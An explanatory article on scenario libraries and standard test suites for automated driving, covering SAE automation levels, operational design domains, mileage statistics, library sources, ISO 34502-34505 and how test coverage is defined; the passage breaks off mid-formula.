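# Scenario libraries and standard test suites for automated driving: how coverage is defined and whether results compare across manufacturers

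## What automated driving tests try to establish

A scenario library is an organised collection of descriptions of traffic situations, such as a car cutting in on a motorway or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Engineers draw tests from it for vehicles that do some or all of their own driving. A standard test suite is narrower. It fixes the test cases, the procedure for running them and the rule for judging the results, so that testers can run the same tests on different manufacturers' vehicles. Developers use these collections to find faults, regulators to decide what may go on sale, and consumer organisations to rank cars. How far anyone can rely on the results depends on coverage, meaning the measured share of a defined set of conditions or situations that the tests include, and on whether a pass means the same for different cars.

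### Driver assistance and automated driving

What a test has to establish depends on how the human and the system divide the driving. The usual reference for this is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both at once, but the driver still has to watch the road, notice what the system misses and correct it. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, and only these systems count as automated driving systems. A Level 3 system can ask a human to take over and relies on that person being ready to respond. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system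 can do the same wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car above Level 0, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

An SAE level applies to the feature in use rather than to the whole car, so the same car may offer Level 1 cruise control on one stretch of road and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature on the next. The manufacturer assigns the level, which describes only the intended roles of the driver and the system. Under SAE's definitions, someone who stops watching the road while a Level 1 feature is on is still the driver.

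The level of automation affects how a test failure should be interpreted. If a car fails to brake for a stationary lorry while a Level 2 system is active, the system may have performed exactly as its maker specified, because the driver was also responsible for spotting the lorry. The same failure cannot be excused this way for a Level 3 or 4 system within its permitted operating conditions. Most public comparisons between manufacturers concern Level 2 systems, commonly called driver assistance systems, and a good score there is evidence about a car with an attentive driver in it.

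A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather, traffic and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for. SAE International's examples include a feature that works only on motorway-type roads, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings, and a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A higher level of automation therefore does not imply a harder driving task. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather has to handle far more. Two Level 3 systems can even have ODDs that do not overlap, in which case no single test is fair to both.

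### From a described cut-in to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail for describing a driving situation, and most of the field has adopted its terms. A tester could use them to describe a cut-in, for example, when testing a motorway system whose ODD includes ordinary daytime traffic.

A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car in the next lane moving into the lane of the vehicle under test, a short way ahead of it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. For example, the vehicle under test might travel at 60 to 130 km/h and the other car at 40 to 130 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres between them as the other car crosses the lane marking, and a lane change that takes 2 to 6 seconds. A concrete scenario uses one value from each range,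 such as 100 km/h, 80 km/h, 20 metres and 3 seconds.

The difficulty of the test depends almost entirely on the values chosen. At the values just given, the vehicle under test closes the gap at 20 km/h and has 3.6 seconds before impact if neither car changes speed. If the other car is travelling at 60 km/h and the gap is half as long, 0.9 seconds remain, hardly longer than an alert driver takes to reach the brake. Both cut-ins come from the same logical scenario. Ten values for each of the four parameters would give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and as Menzel and colleagues point out, continuous ranges yield an unlimited number.

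A test requires a concrete scenario and a statement of what the vehicle ought to do. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) accordingly defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria. Concrete scenarios also differ in how much they specify. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates those that are concrete down to the trajectory from those that are concrete only in their attributes. Two laboratories that agree on the speeds, gap and duration of a cut-in can still steer the other car along different curves, and a system that predicts lane changes from early sideways movement may react sooner to one curve than to the other.

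*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses "scenario category" for a group of scenarios that share a description in words. The category "cut-in", for example, includes every possible cut-in. The paper also attaches tags to individual scenarios, such as "actor at left" for a cut-in during which a third vehicle blocks the escape to the left. Later coverage calculations use tags of this kind.

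### Why mileage is not enough

Scenario libraries and test suites would be unnecessary if a manufacturer could drive the car for long enough and count the crashes. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates how long that would take. Researchers usually cite its result as the reason for testing by scenario.

Their simplest calculation assumes a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a fatality, the probability of $n$ such miles in a row is $R^n$. A fatality-free run of $n$ miles then supports the claim that reliability is at least $R$ with confidence $C = 1 - R^n$, which gives

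$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}.$$

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With that rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives an $n$ of 275 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

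That is the best case. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died. To show that it is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, it would need 11 billion miles, or roughly five centuries for the same hundred cars. For an improvement of 5% the figure is 215 billion. Less severe events are more common and need far fewer miles:

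| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no such event in the run | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% lower than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

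The figures assume that every mile carries the same risk, that the system does not change during the run, and that the human rate is known exactly. These assumptions mostly make the method look better than it is. Kalra and Paddock noted that the human rate is uncertain, since police records miss many crashes and the American fatality rate changes over time. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but has since risen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, with a jump from 1.11 to 1.37 during the pandemic. At 1.37, the 275 million miles fall to about 219 million, which does not change the argument.

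*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raised a more technical objection, criticising RAND and two carmaking-industry models for using the normal distribution, a poor approximation when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which RAND calculated without that approximation, and it hardly matters for the 11 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 99 fatalities. It matters more for very safe fleets. For a fleet with half the human fatality rate, the same RAND formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, over which only six deaths would be expected, whereas Kalra and Paddock themselves restricted the approximation to counts above 30.

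By the end of June 2026, ten years after the RAND calculation, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in several American cities without a human driver. That is enough to compare injuries, and Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo says it is still not enough to establish a difference in deaths. The RAND calculation has therefore held up on deaths, but its more pessimistic reading, that road evidence would take too long to be of any use, was wrong.

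Statistics aside, mileage is a poor tool for this purpose because the evidence arrives only after the cars are on the road. It also combines many versions of the software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Only some companies publish their mileage, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) observes that studies of crash rates are confined to those operators.

Crash rates also depend on where the miles are driven. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so two equally good fleets in those cities could have very different raw rates. Even for a single fleet, results depend on which crashes are counted. Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers is in San Francisco, at 90%. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covered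 about 50 million Waymo miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), and measured a broader crash rate. By that measure, San Francisco had the smallest reduction of three cities, 35% against 76% in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside road driving, including simulation and scenario testing, and warned that uncertainty would remain even then. The call for other methods is now standard. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) open their review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, with the argument that road testing would take billions of kilometres, so testers should look for difficult situations instead of waiting for them. However, scenario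 results do not measure risk directly, as a crash rate does, so testers need a further argument to connect them to risk.

### Simulation, track and public road

A tester can run the cut-in in three places. In simulation, a computer can routinely run 10,000 variants, nobody gets hurt when the system fails, and the whole set can run again after each software update. Simulation also allows tests that would be too dangerous elsewhere. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in the place of the drivers involved. The system avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But such a result applies to the real car only to the extent that the models of its sensors, brakes and tyres are accurate, and only if the simulated road users behave as people do. For example,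 if the simulated radar never loses a target in spray, the tests can't show what happens when the real radar does. Assembling a simulation that is valid enough for its purpose is itself a research problem, which *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) addresses.

A closed-track test uses the real car, with its real sensors and brakes, and a soft dummy vehicle that moves at a chosen speed and cuts in at a chosen gap. The tester controls the parameters but can run few tests. At ten minutes a run, the 10,000 variants would take 69 days without a break, so a track programme samples a few points from the ranges and provides little evidence about the values between them. The track also lacks most of the clutter of real traffic, so a system that brakes well for one dummy may do worse when it must also monitor four other cars and a motorcycle.

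Public-road tests take place in real conditions, where events occur at their natural frequency and testers meet situations that nobody had thought to put in the library. Testers cannot arrange a cut-in at 20 metres, so they record the drive and look afterwards for cut-ins whose values fall within the ranges of a logical scenario. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) sets out this matching procedure. When a trained safety driver takes the wheel to prevent a crash, the test no longer shows what the car would have done, and engineers have to use a model to work it out. None of the three settings can replace the other two, and the United Nations' assessment method for approving these systems combines them.

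### Comparing two manufacturers

When two manufacturers each announce that their motorway system passes the cut-in test, a buyer or regulator can rank one system above the other only if four conditions hold. First, both systems must have faced the same scenarios at the same parameter values, because a cut-in at 10 metres is a different test from a cut-in at 40 metres. Second, both must have been judged by the same pass criterion. One laboratory may require only that the cars do not touch, while another may also require braking gentle enough not to endanger the traffic behind. Third, the results must repeat, both when the same laboratory runs the test again and when a different track or simulator is used. Otherwise, the difference between the two systems' scores may be smaller than the variation in each system's own score. Fourth, the score must have a known relation to risk on the road, so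 that the car with the better score can be expected to injure fewer people.

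## How scenario libraries are built

Scenario libraries draw on three main kinds of material: experts' analysis of what might go wrong, recordings of ordinary driving, and records of crashes. The choice of material determines much of what the tests can reveal. Large libraries usually combine them, because each kind has gaps that another can partly fill.

### Expert analysis

An expert analysis begins with the ODD. For a motorway system, engineers list the road types, speeds, weather and road users the ODD includes, then look for combinations that could end in harm. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a framework for testing automated driving systems on motorways, describes two starting points for this search. One is the traffic. Engineers go through the situations the ODD allows and identify risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. At this stage they consider only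 general physical limits, such as every sensor's limited field of view. The other starting point is the system itself, whose designers may know, for instance, which objects its image classifier tends to confuse.

Either way, the engineers are trying to fill in a chain of events. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) sets out this chain in a review of 86 papers. A triggering condition, such as glare, makes the camera miss the car ahead. If the camera misses it in only one image, the tracking software will probably bridge the gap and nothing happens. If the camera misses it for longer, the system fails to brake, which causes harm only in a situation with no margin for error, such as a short gap at motorway speed. An expert's cut-in scenario would therefore combine low sun with a close cut-in, since neither tests the system much alone.

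The main advantage of this route is that it needs no data, so engineers can write a scenario that nobody has recorded, for a vehicle that does not yet exist. An openly published example is exida's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), from a European project on AI in safety-critical systems.

A library compiled from expert knowledge omits any scenario the experts fail to imagine. It also lacks data on how often each scenario occurs, so it can give a once-a-decade event the same weight as a daily one. Structured methods help experts identify scenarios but produce long lists. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, note that STPA, a widely used hazard analysis based on systems theory, can yield a large number of scenarios, few of which are edge cases.

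The ODD is a less obvious source of bias. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that developers typically base its environmental limits on the conditions the system can handle rather than those it will encounter. If the ODD excludes heavy rain, an analysis of the ODD will contain no heavy rain, even though a car on a long motorway trip will eventually encounter some.

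### Recorded driving

The second route starts from recordings of real traffic, made by vehicles with cameras, radar and satellite positioning or by cameras on bridges and drones. Software then searches the recordings for scenarios. Recordings show how people really drive, including combinations of scenarios that an expert would be unlikely to write down. De Gelder and colleagues give the example of a car being overtaken in a tunnel, which involves at least five overlapping scenarios, among them a cut-in and a drive through a tunnel. Recordings also provide exposure, the number of times per hour that a scenario occurs, which is needed to turn test results into an estimate of risk.

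Scenario libraries built from driving data can miss rare events. De Gelder and colleagues report that a fleet can drive millions of kilometres and still encounter a new scenario, and that no single organisation could therefore collect a reasonably complete set for an ODD covering several EU countries.

The equipment used to record traffic also introduces biases. A vehicle with only forward-looking sensors may miss a cyclist who approaches from the side. A drone can record every vehicle at a junction, so each can serve in turn as the ego vehicle (the vehicle at the centre of a scenario), but the data cover only that junction. Some fleets save storage by recording only when the car brakes harder than a set limit, which leaves out emergencies where the driver swerved instead of braking.

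Recording quality also tends to drop in the conditions that matter most. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the recording car passed a flyover while changing lanes, and glare made its camera lose the lane markings. The paper's software can bridge such a gap for the recording car's own lane changes. But it assigns no tags to another vehicle when that vehicle leaves the sensors' view, so a scenario involving it may never reach the library.

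### Crash records

Crash investigators use damage, skid marks, witness statements and sometimes a data recorder in the car to estimate each vehicle's speed and path in the seconds before impact. An engineer can then simulate those seconds and replace one of the drivers with the system under test, as Waymo did with fatal crashes from Chandler.

Scenarios drawn from crash data are arguably the most relevant, since each is based on an event that caused injury or damage, and crash databases usually record how severe the injuries were. The European consumer programme Euro NCAP has traditionally chosen its scenarios largely from crash statistics, while also considering what can be staged on a test track at reasonable cost.

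Reconstruction can introduce errors, however. A car that skids 30 metres to a halt was travelling at about 73 km/h if the coefficient of friction was 0.7, and at about 78 km/h if it was 0.8. Investigators also see few of the conflicts that drivers resolved in time. The most serious bias is that the records come mostly from crashes of human-driven cars. Those crashes often involve drink, fatigue or distraction, which don't affect an automated system, and never involve errors peculiar to software, such as braking hard for a shadow. A library built only from crash records would therefore test how the system handles human mistakes but would seldom trigger software errors.

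### One cut-in, from sensor to test case

StreetWise, the scenario database of the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses object data rather than images. Its software follows each road user over time, with an identity, a type, a position and a speed. For example, if a car from the left lane moves in ahead of a recording vehicle travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, the software follows that car as one such object. Object data take up roughly a hundredth of the storage that images need, and the method does not depend on the make of sensor.

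Detection comes first. The radar measures that the other car is 20 km/h slower, and adding the recording vehicle's own speed gives 80 km/h. For every instant $k$, the software of de Gelder and colleagues also calculates $l(k)$, the distance by which the other car lies to the right of the recording vehicle's left-hand lane marking. While the car is still in its own lane the value is negative. A lane change has occurred when

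$$l(k-1) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad l(k) > 0.$$

The software then searches backwards to the last instant at which the car was hardly moving sideways, and forwards to the instant at which it has settled in its new lane. Suppose these are 3 seconds apart. With a higher threshold for "hardly moving", the software would measure a shorter lane change from the same recording. Thresholds can also make the software miss events entirely. According to *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023), a simple test for turning, which requires the car to rotate faster than a set rate for a set time, would miss both quick turns and slow ones.

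The next step is parameter fitting, in which the software replaces the recorded motion with fitted curves and a few key values: 100 km/h, 80 km/h, a gap of 20 metres and a duration of 3 seconds. StreetWise keeps these instead of the raw sensor data, so it loses anything the curves cannot express, such as a brief wobble before the lane change.

The software also attaches tags. It derives some from the motion, such as "changing lane right" and "in front of ego". It adds others, such as the number of lanes or the presence of rain, by matching the position and time to maps and weather records. A user who wants cut-ins searches for a combination of tags, and a tag such as "changing lane" is useful in many other searches too.

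So far the library holds one concrete scenario. A logical scenario needs ranges, which come from many recorded cut-ins. From these, analysts estimate how often each value occurs, for example by kernel density estimation, which places a small hump over every observed value and adds the humps together. They then have to decide where the range should end. De Gelder and colleagues propose a limit based on frequency. If cut-ins occur $E[n]$ times per hour and a share $p$ of them falls between the lower and upper limits, the limits should satisfy

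$$E[n]\,(1-p) = \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the hourly rate below which an event no longer counts as reasonably foreseeable. With two cut-ins an hour and a rate of one event per thousand hours, the range may leave out one cut-in in 2,000. Nothing in the data determines $\epsilon$, and a library that uses a stricter value, or recordings from a country with denser traffic, will store a different range under the same name.

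An engineer creates a test by drawing values from the logical scenario. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes drawing them at random from the fitted distributions, which gives realistic but mostly easy tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sorts cut-ins by the braking needed to avoid a collision. If the car cutting in then keeps a constant speed, the braking needed is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap. The recorded cut-in needs only 0.8 m/s², while one at 60 km/h with a 10-metre gap needs 6.2 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The method discards cases that need little or no action and cases where no car could avoid a collision, then divides the rest into small cells and tests the centre of each.

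The engineer still has to add a road, starting positions, a model of how the other car behaves and a pass criterion before anyone can run the test. This step also introduces simplifications, such as varying only some quantities. The method just described varies relative speed and distance. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) varies the other car's distance, its speed and the duration of the lane change, but fixes the speed of the vehicle under test. Menzel's four-parameter cut-in also varies the speed of the vehicle under test. Three laboratories could therefore each report that they had swept the whole range of "the cut-in" even though they had run different experiments.

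### Layers and file formats

A library needs a consistent way of taking a scenario apart, or users will describe the same road in incompatible ways. The best-known scheme comes from PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway automation that finished in 2019. It sorts everything in a scenario into six layers:

| Layer | Contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Geometry, lanes, surface | Three straight lanes, dry asphalt |
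| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs, barriers, other fixed structures | A 130 km/h limit and a central barrier |
| 3. Temporary changes | Roadworks, diversions, temporary markings | None |
| 4. Moving objects | Road users and their manoeuvres | The car that cuts in |
| 5. Environment | Weather and light | Clear, low sun |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, messages between vehicles | Map of the motorway |

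Engineers can change one layer and keep the others fixed, for example by repeating the cut-in among roadworks. But the layers affect each other. Rain, which belongs to layer 5, also reduces grip and makes other drivers slow down, so a test that adds rain without either effect only tests how rain affects the sensors.

The industry association ASAM maintains file formats for exchanging scenarios between laboratories. According to *A Reproducible Reference Architecture for Automated Driving Scenario Databases* (2026), OpenDRIVE contains the road geometry, OpenSCENARIO the behaviour of the road users, and OpenLABEL the tags. A laboratory in Japan can therefore load a German motorway and the manoeuvre that took place on it without recreating either. The paper also proposes that every scenario package include checksums and version numbers, so that two laboratories could show they started from identical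 files.

Tests that use identical scenario files can still differ, because the files do not cover the simulator's own models or the pass criterion. In their review of scenario metrics, De Gelder and colleagues observe that a correct OpenSCENARIO file can also describe two vehicles driving through each other, or omit important details, and they recommend looking at the scenario in a viewer.

A newer version of the format, OpenSCENARIO DSL, lets the author state what should happen and leave the details open, for instance that a car cuts in between 5 and 60 metres ahead. A program then has to find a run that fits the description. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) write in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* that the language lacked a systematic way to do this and that they knew of no open-source tool for it. Their tool uses logic programming to find an abstract plan, turns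 the plan into drivable trajectories and checks the finished simulation against the description, all within minutes. It can also produce many different runs from one description. That is useful for finding faults, but a suite for comparing manufacturers would have to distribute the finished trajectories.

### Adding edge cases

Recorded driving is overwhelmingly uneventful, so library builders deliberately add rare cases. Hodge and colleagues define edge cases as statistical outliers at the boundaries of the ODD. These cases are not necessarily dangerous, and common scenarios can be dangerous too.

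The method closest to the data extends the tail of a measured distribution. An analyst takes, say, the braking that each recorded cut-in demanded, keeps only the values $X$ above some high threshold $u$, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how slowly the tail thins out. Extreme value theory justifies this shape for a wide class of distributions when the threshold is high enough, and the analyst can then sample cut-ins more severe than any on record. But only a few observations lie above a high threshold, and the estimated frequency of severe cut-ins is sensitive to $\xi$. Raising $\xi$ from zero to 0.2 makes the estimate almost eight times as high for a cut-in that exceeds the threshold by $6\sigma$.

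Optimisation searches for scenarios that cause failures, regardless of how often those scenarios occur. A program simulates one cut-in, scores how close it came to a collision and uses the score to choose the parameter values for the next simulation. Judging how well such a search works requires a reference map of where the failures are. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, the map for a cut-in with three parameters took a 30 × 30 × 30 grid, or 27,000 simulations. A fourth parameter with 30 values would raise the number to 810,000. Search is supposed to find the same dangerous regions in far fewer runs, but Hodge and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms need extensive configuration. They also note that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes cause problems, can take millions of rounds of training.

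A third method combines rare conditions. If low sun, a wet road and a car cutting in closely were independent and each present 1% of the time, they would coincide in one moment in a million, but a test engineer can combine them in an afternoon. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a milder example, a cut-in while another vehicle occupies the lane to the left. De Gelder and colleagues describe Waymo similarly combining elements of scenarios its cars had encountered. The resulting scenarios are believable, but their frequency cannot be estimated reliably because real conditions are seldom independent. For instance, a wet road under low sun produces its own glare.

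Generative models are the newest source of scenarios. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 31 studies that use language models, diffusion models and related techniques to write scenarios or produce trajectories and sensor data. They found no standard measure of output quality, and warned that a language model's scenario may read well but require a movement no car could make. All the earlier surveys they compared listed validation as a major challenge.

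Hodge and colleagues try to address this by checking every scenario twice. One language model writes scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, a second model critiques them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The program then either varies the scenarios that caused problems or tries new ones. It runs on a laptop and found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline generators they compared it with. However, the scenarios consist of obstacles, waypoints and goals, as in robot navigation, so it is unclear how well the method would handle motorway traffic, where other road users react.

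### Tuning a library to one system's failures

Failure searches help a manufacturer improve its own system efficiently, but they are a poor way to build a test for all manufacturers, because a scenario can be hard for one car and easy for another.

Suppose one automated car relies on a wide-angle camera and another on a radar that sees 10 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Each is driving at 100 km/h when a car in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side and travelling at the same speed, moves over in 3 seconds and then brakes.

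If the gap is 10 metres, the camera car can detect the other car from the start of the lane change, but the radar car can't, because its beam reaches only about 1.8 metres to the side at that distance. The middle of the other car enters the beam halfway through the lane change, 1.5 seconds later, and by then the radar car has travelled 42 metres. If the gap is 40 metres, the radar can also detect the other car from the start. If the sun is low at that distance, the camera may lose the other car in the glare, while the radar is unaffected.

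If an optimiser searches for the camera car's failures and stores a hundred of them as a test suite, the suite will consist of low-sun cut-ins. The camera car fails every test because the suite was built from its failures, while the radar car passes most of them and appears far safer. A search against the radar car would store close cut-ins and reverse the ranking. The bias may later change direction, because the manufacturer whose car supplied the failures can fix exactly those and then score better than rivals who have never seen them.

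ISO 34502 recommends analysing the traffic because the results then apply to different systems with the same scenario space, but it adds that the most dangerous parameter values still depend on factors such as the number and positions of the sensors. Selecting scenarios by required braking, as in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, is fairer because the required braking is the same for every car in the same position, but this method does not account for glare. Pooling failures from several manufacturers would capture weaknesses related to both braking and glare, but it would still favour a newcomer whose failures were not in the pool.

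### The main libraries

WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, and the company Deepen AI opened Safety Pool, a British scenario library, to outside users on 22 September 2022, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *World's largest scenario database for Automated Vehicles is now open to public* (2022). It holds more than 250,000 scenarios. eeNews Europe's *World's largest public database launched for testing driverless cars* reports that the first ones came from both expert analysis and data. Many of the library's scenarios focus on finding failures in automated vehicles, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, so it matters which vehicles' failures they find. Users earn credits by contributing scenarios, which Safety Pool scores for validity and individuality, and spend the credits on access to other scenarios.

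The headline number is a poor measure of variety, because 25 logical scenarios, each expanded into 10,000 variants like the cut-in, would make a quarter of a million. Sources also differ on participation. The University of Warwick reports more than 150 organisations, while Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public* reports more than 450. The university also says that British regulators will use the library when approving automated driving systems, which would give it a standing that few other libraries have.

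StreetWise is both a method and a library. Its software can detect dozens of scenario categories in driving data, mostly common motorway and urban ones. TNO grades the maturity of each category on a five-step scale, from a situation someone has noticed to a stable definition with accurate statistics. The data come from instrumented vehicles and, increasingly, from other sources. TNO (2025) announced that StreetWise can take in trajectories from DeepScenario, a company that extracts them from recorded traffic.

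Companies can also run the software on their own recordings. Automotive World reports that Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company owned by Daimler Truck, does this and keeps the original scenarios confidential. Two manufacturers may therefore both test with StreetWise but use entirely different scenarios.

Academic collections are easier to access. CommonRoad, which researchers use mainly to compare motion-planning software, offers more than 60,000 scenarios online with open-source tools. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) presents a database from RWTH Aachen University that is built from recorded traffic and has a public demonstration.

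Japan's counterpart is SAKURA, a government-funded project that has collected motorway traffic data for a national database. Autonomous Vehicle International lists it among the most popular scenario databases but does not give its size or terms of access. In China, the state-owned testing and research centre CATARC has built a national library from recorded driving and runs a programme of in-depth crash investigation. The library's size and access rules are harder for outsiders to establish than Safety Pool's.

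The European Union has tried to connect existing scenario libraries rather than build another. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an account of one partner's work published on the EU's research website, scenario databases had until then been developed in isolation, often in national or private projects without common standards. CORDIS reports that the SUNRISE project, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025, designed a platform from which a user can query several external databases at once and assign the results to simulation or track tests, while the databases stay with their owners. These queries require terms such as "cut-in" to have the same meaning in every database, so SUNRISE published an ontology, a formal vocabulary with defined relations between its terms.

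A successor, SYNERGIES, has 28 partners and a budget of €18.6 million, and runs until May 2027, according to ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership. It is meant to connect databases including Safety Pool, StreetWise and the French library ADScene, according to CCAM's *SYNERGIES*. Connected Automated Driving's *SYNERGIES Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that the platform opened in July 2026, with a second public release planned for the following months.

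Linked libraries make scenarios easier to find, but De Gelder and colleagues warn that pooling data from different sources gives inaccurate distributions, because a drone over a junction and a lorry on a motorway record different traffic. Adding a crash database would distort the frequencies even more.

### What ISO 34502 to 34505 standardise

Four international standards cover the steps from an ODD to a test case:

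| Standard | What it standardises | What manufacturers who follow it share |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502:2022 | A process for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and similar roads | The steps of the evaluation |
| ISO 34503 | The description of an ODD | The terms in which they state operating conditions |
| ISO 34504:2024 | The categorisation of scenarios by tags | The labels on their scenarios |
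| ISO 34505:2025 | The evaluation of scenarios and their extension into test cases | The form of a test case |

None of the four includes a fixed list of tests that every manufacturer must run. ISO 34502 comes closest, with annexes on critical scenarios that arise from traffic, perception and vehicle control. ISO classes all of these annexes as informative, meaning they impose no requirements. The standard calls for the manufacturer to define the relevant scenario space and derive concrete tests from it.

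ISO 34503 and 34504 provide a common vocabulary. StreetWise, for example, adapted its tags from ISO 34504, in which "changing lane" is divided into left, right and double lane changes. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), which applies to Level 3 and above, requires a test case to have an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. It also describes how to rank scenarios by criteria such as frequency, criticality and complexity. Two manufacturers could follow all four standards and still submit different cut-ins to a regulator, with different gaps and expected results.

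## How coverage is defined and calculated

Manufacturers who follow the same standards can still choose different tests, so each needs a way to show how much its own tests include. The usual way is a coverage figure, which is a fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{items in a defined set that the library or tests include}}{\text{all items in the defined set}}.$$

Coverage is hard to calculate mainly because the denominator is hard to define. A manufacturer's claim to have covered 95% means little unless the manufacturer states what the 95% is a percentage of.

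In their review of scenario metrics, de Gelder and colleagues adopt two conditions for a useful coverage metric from earlier work on testing robots. The metric must be a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven and the number of scenarios in a library don't qualify, because neither has an upper limit. The number of failures found doesn't qualify either, because nobody knows how many remain.

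A coverage score out of 100 is not necessarily the percentage of an ODD that a method covers. In their survey of generative methods, Zhou and colleagues give each method an "ODD Coverage Score", which is the average of six ratings for criteria such as road types, traffic rules and how easily a user can control the scenarios. Each rating runs from 0.10 to 1.00, so the lowest possible score is 10.

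### Four denominators

Engineers use at least four different denominators, and the same test programme can score well on one and badly on another.

| Denominator | What 80% means for a motorway system | What 100% can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the ODD | The library has scenarios for 80% of the listed conditions | Conditions that nobody listed |
| Events in the recorded data | The extracted scenarios account for 80% of the recorded time or road users | Events that never happened during recording |
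| Parameter values within a logical scenario | The tests include 80% of the cells into which engineers divided the ranges | A failure between two tested values |
| Requirements to be tested | At least one test addresses 80% of the requirements | A hazard for which nobody wrote a requirement |

*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) likewise lists requirements coverage separately from the coverage of scenarios and situations. Suppose a motorway system has 50 requirements, one of which is to restore a safe distance after a cut-in. Testing one gentle cut-in at 40 metres would cover that requirement and raise requirements coverage by 2 percentage points, although thousands of harder cut-ins would remain untested.

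The right-hand column concerns completeness, meaning whether the defined set leaves out anything relevant. Researchers cannot judge this from a coverage figure, so they use separate statistical methods to estimate how many kinds of scenario nobody has yet recorded.

Software engineers can also measure coverage inside the system, for example as the share of lines of code that the tests execute. For neural networks, the review by de Gelder and colleagues describes "neuron coverage", the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. These figures can help a developer find parts of its own software that the tests miss, but they are no use for comparing manufacturers, because each manufacturer's networks have different neurons.

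### Counting categories and tags

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, proposed four formulas, one for the conditions in an ODD and three for recorded data. The ODD formula needs a list of $p$ scenario categories, such as cut-in, and a list of $q$ tags, such as rain. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of scenarios in category $i$ that have tag $j$, and $n$ is the number of examples required for each pairing, then

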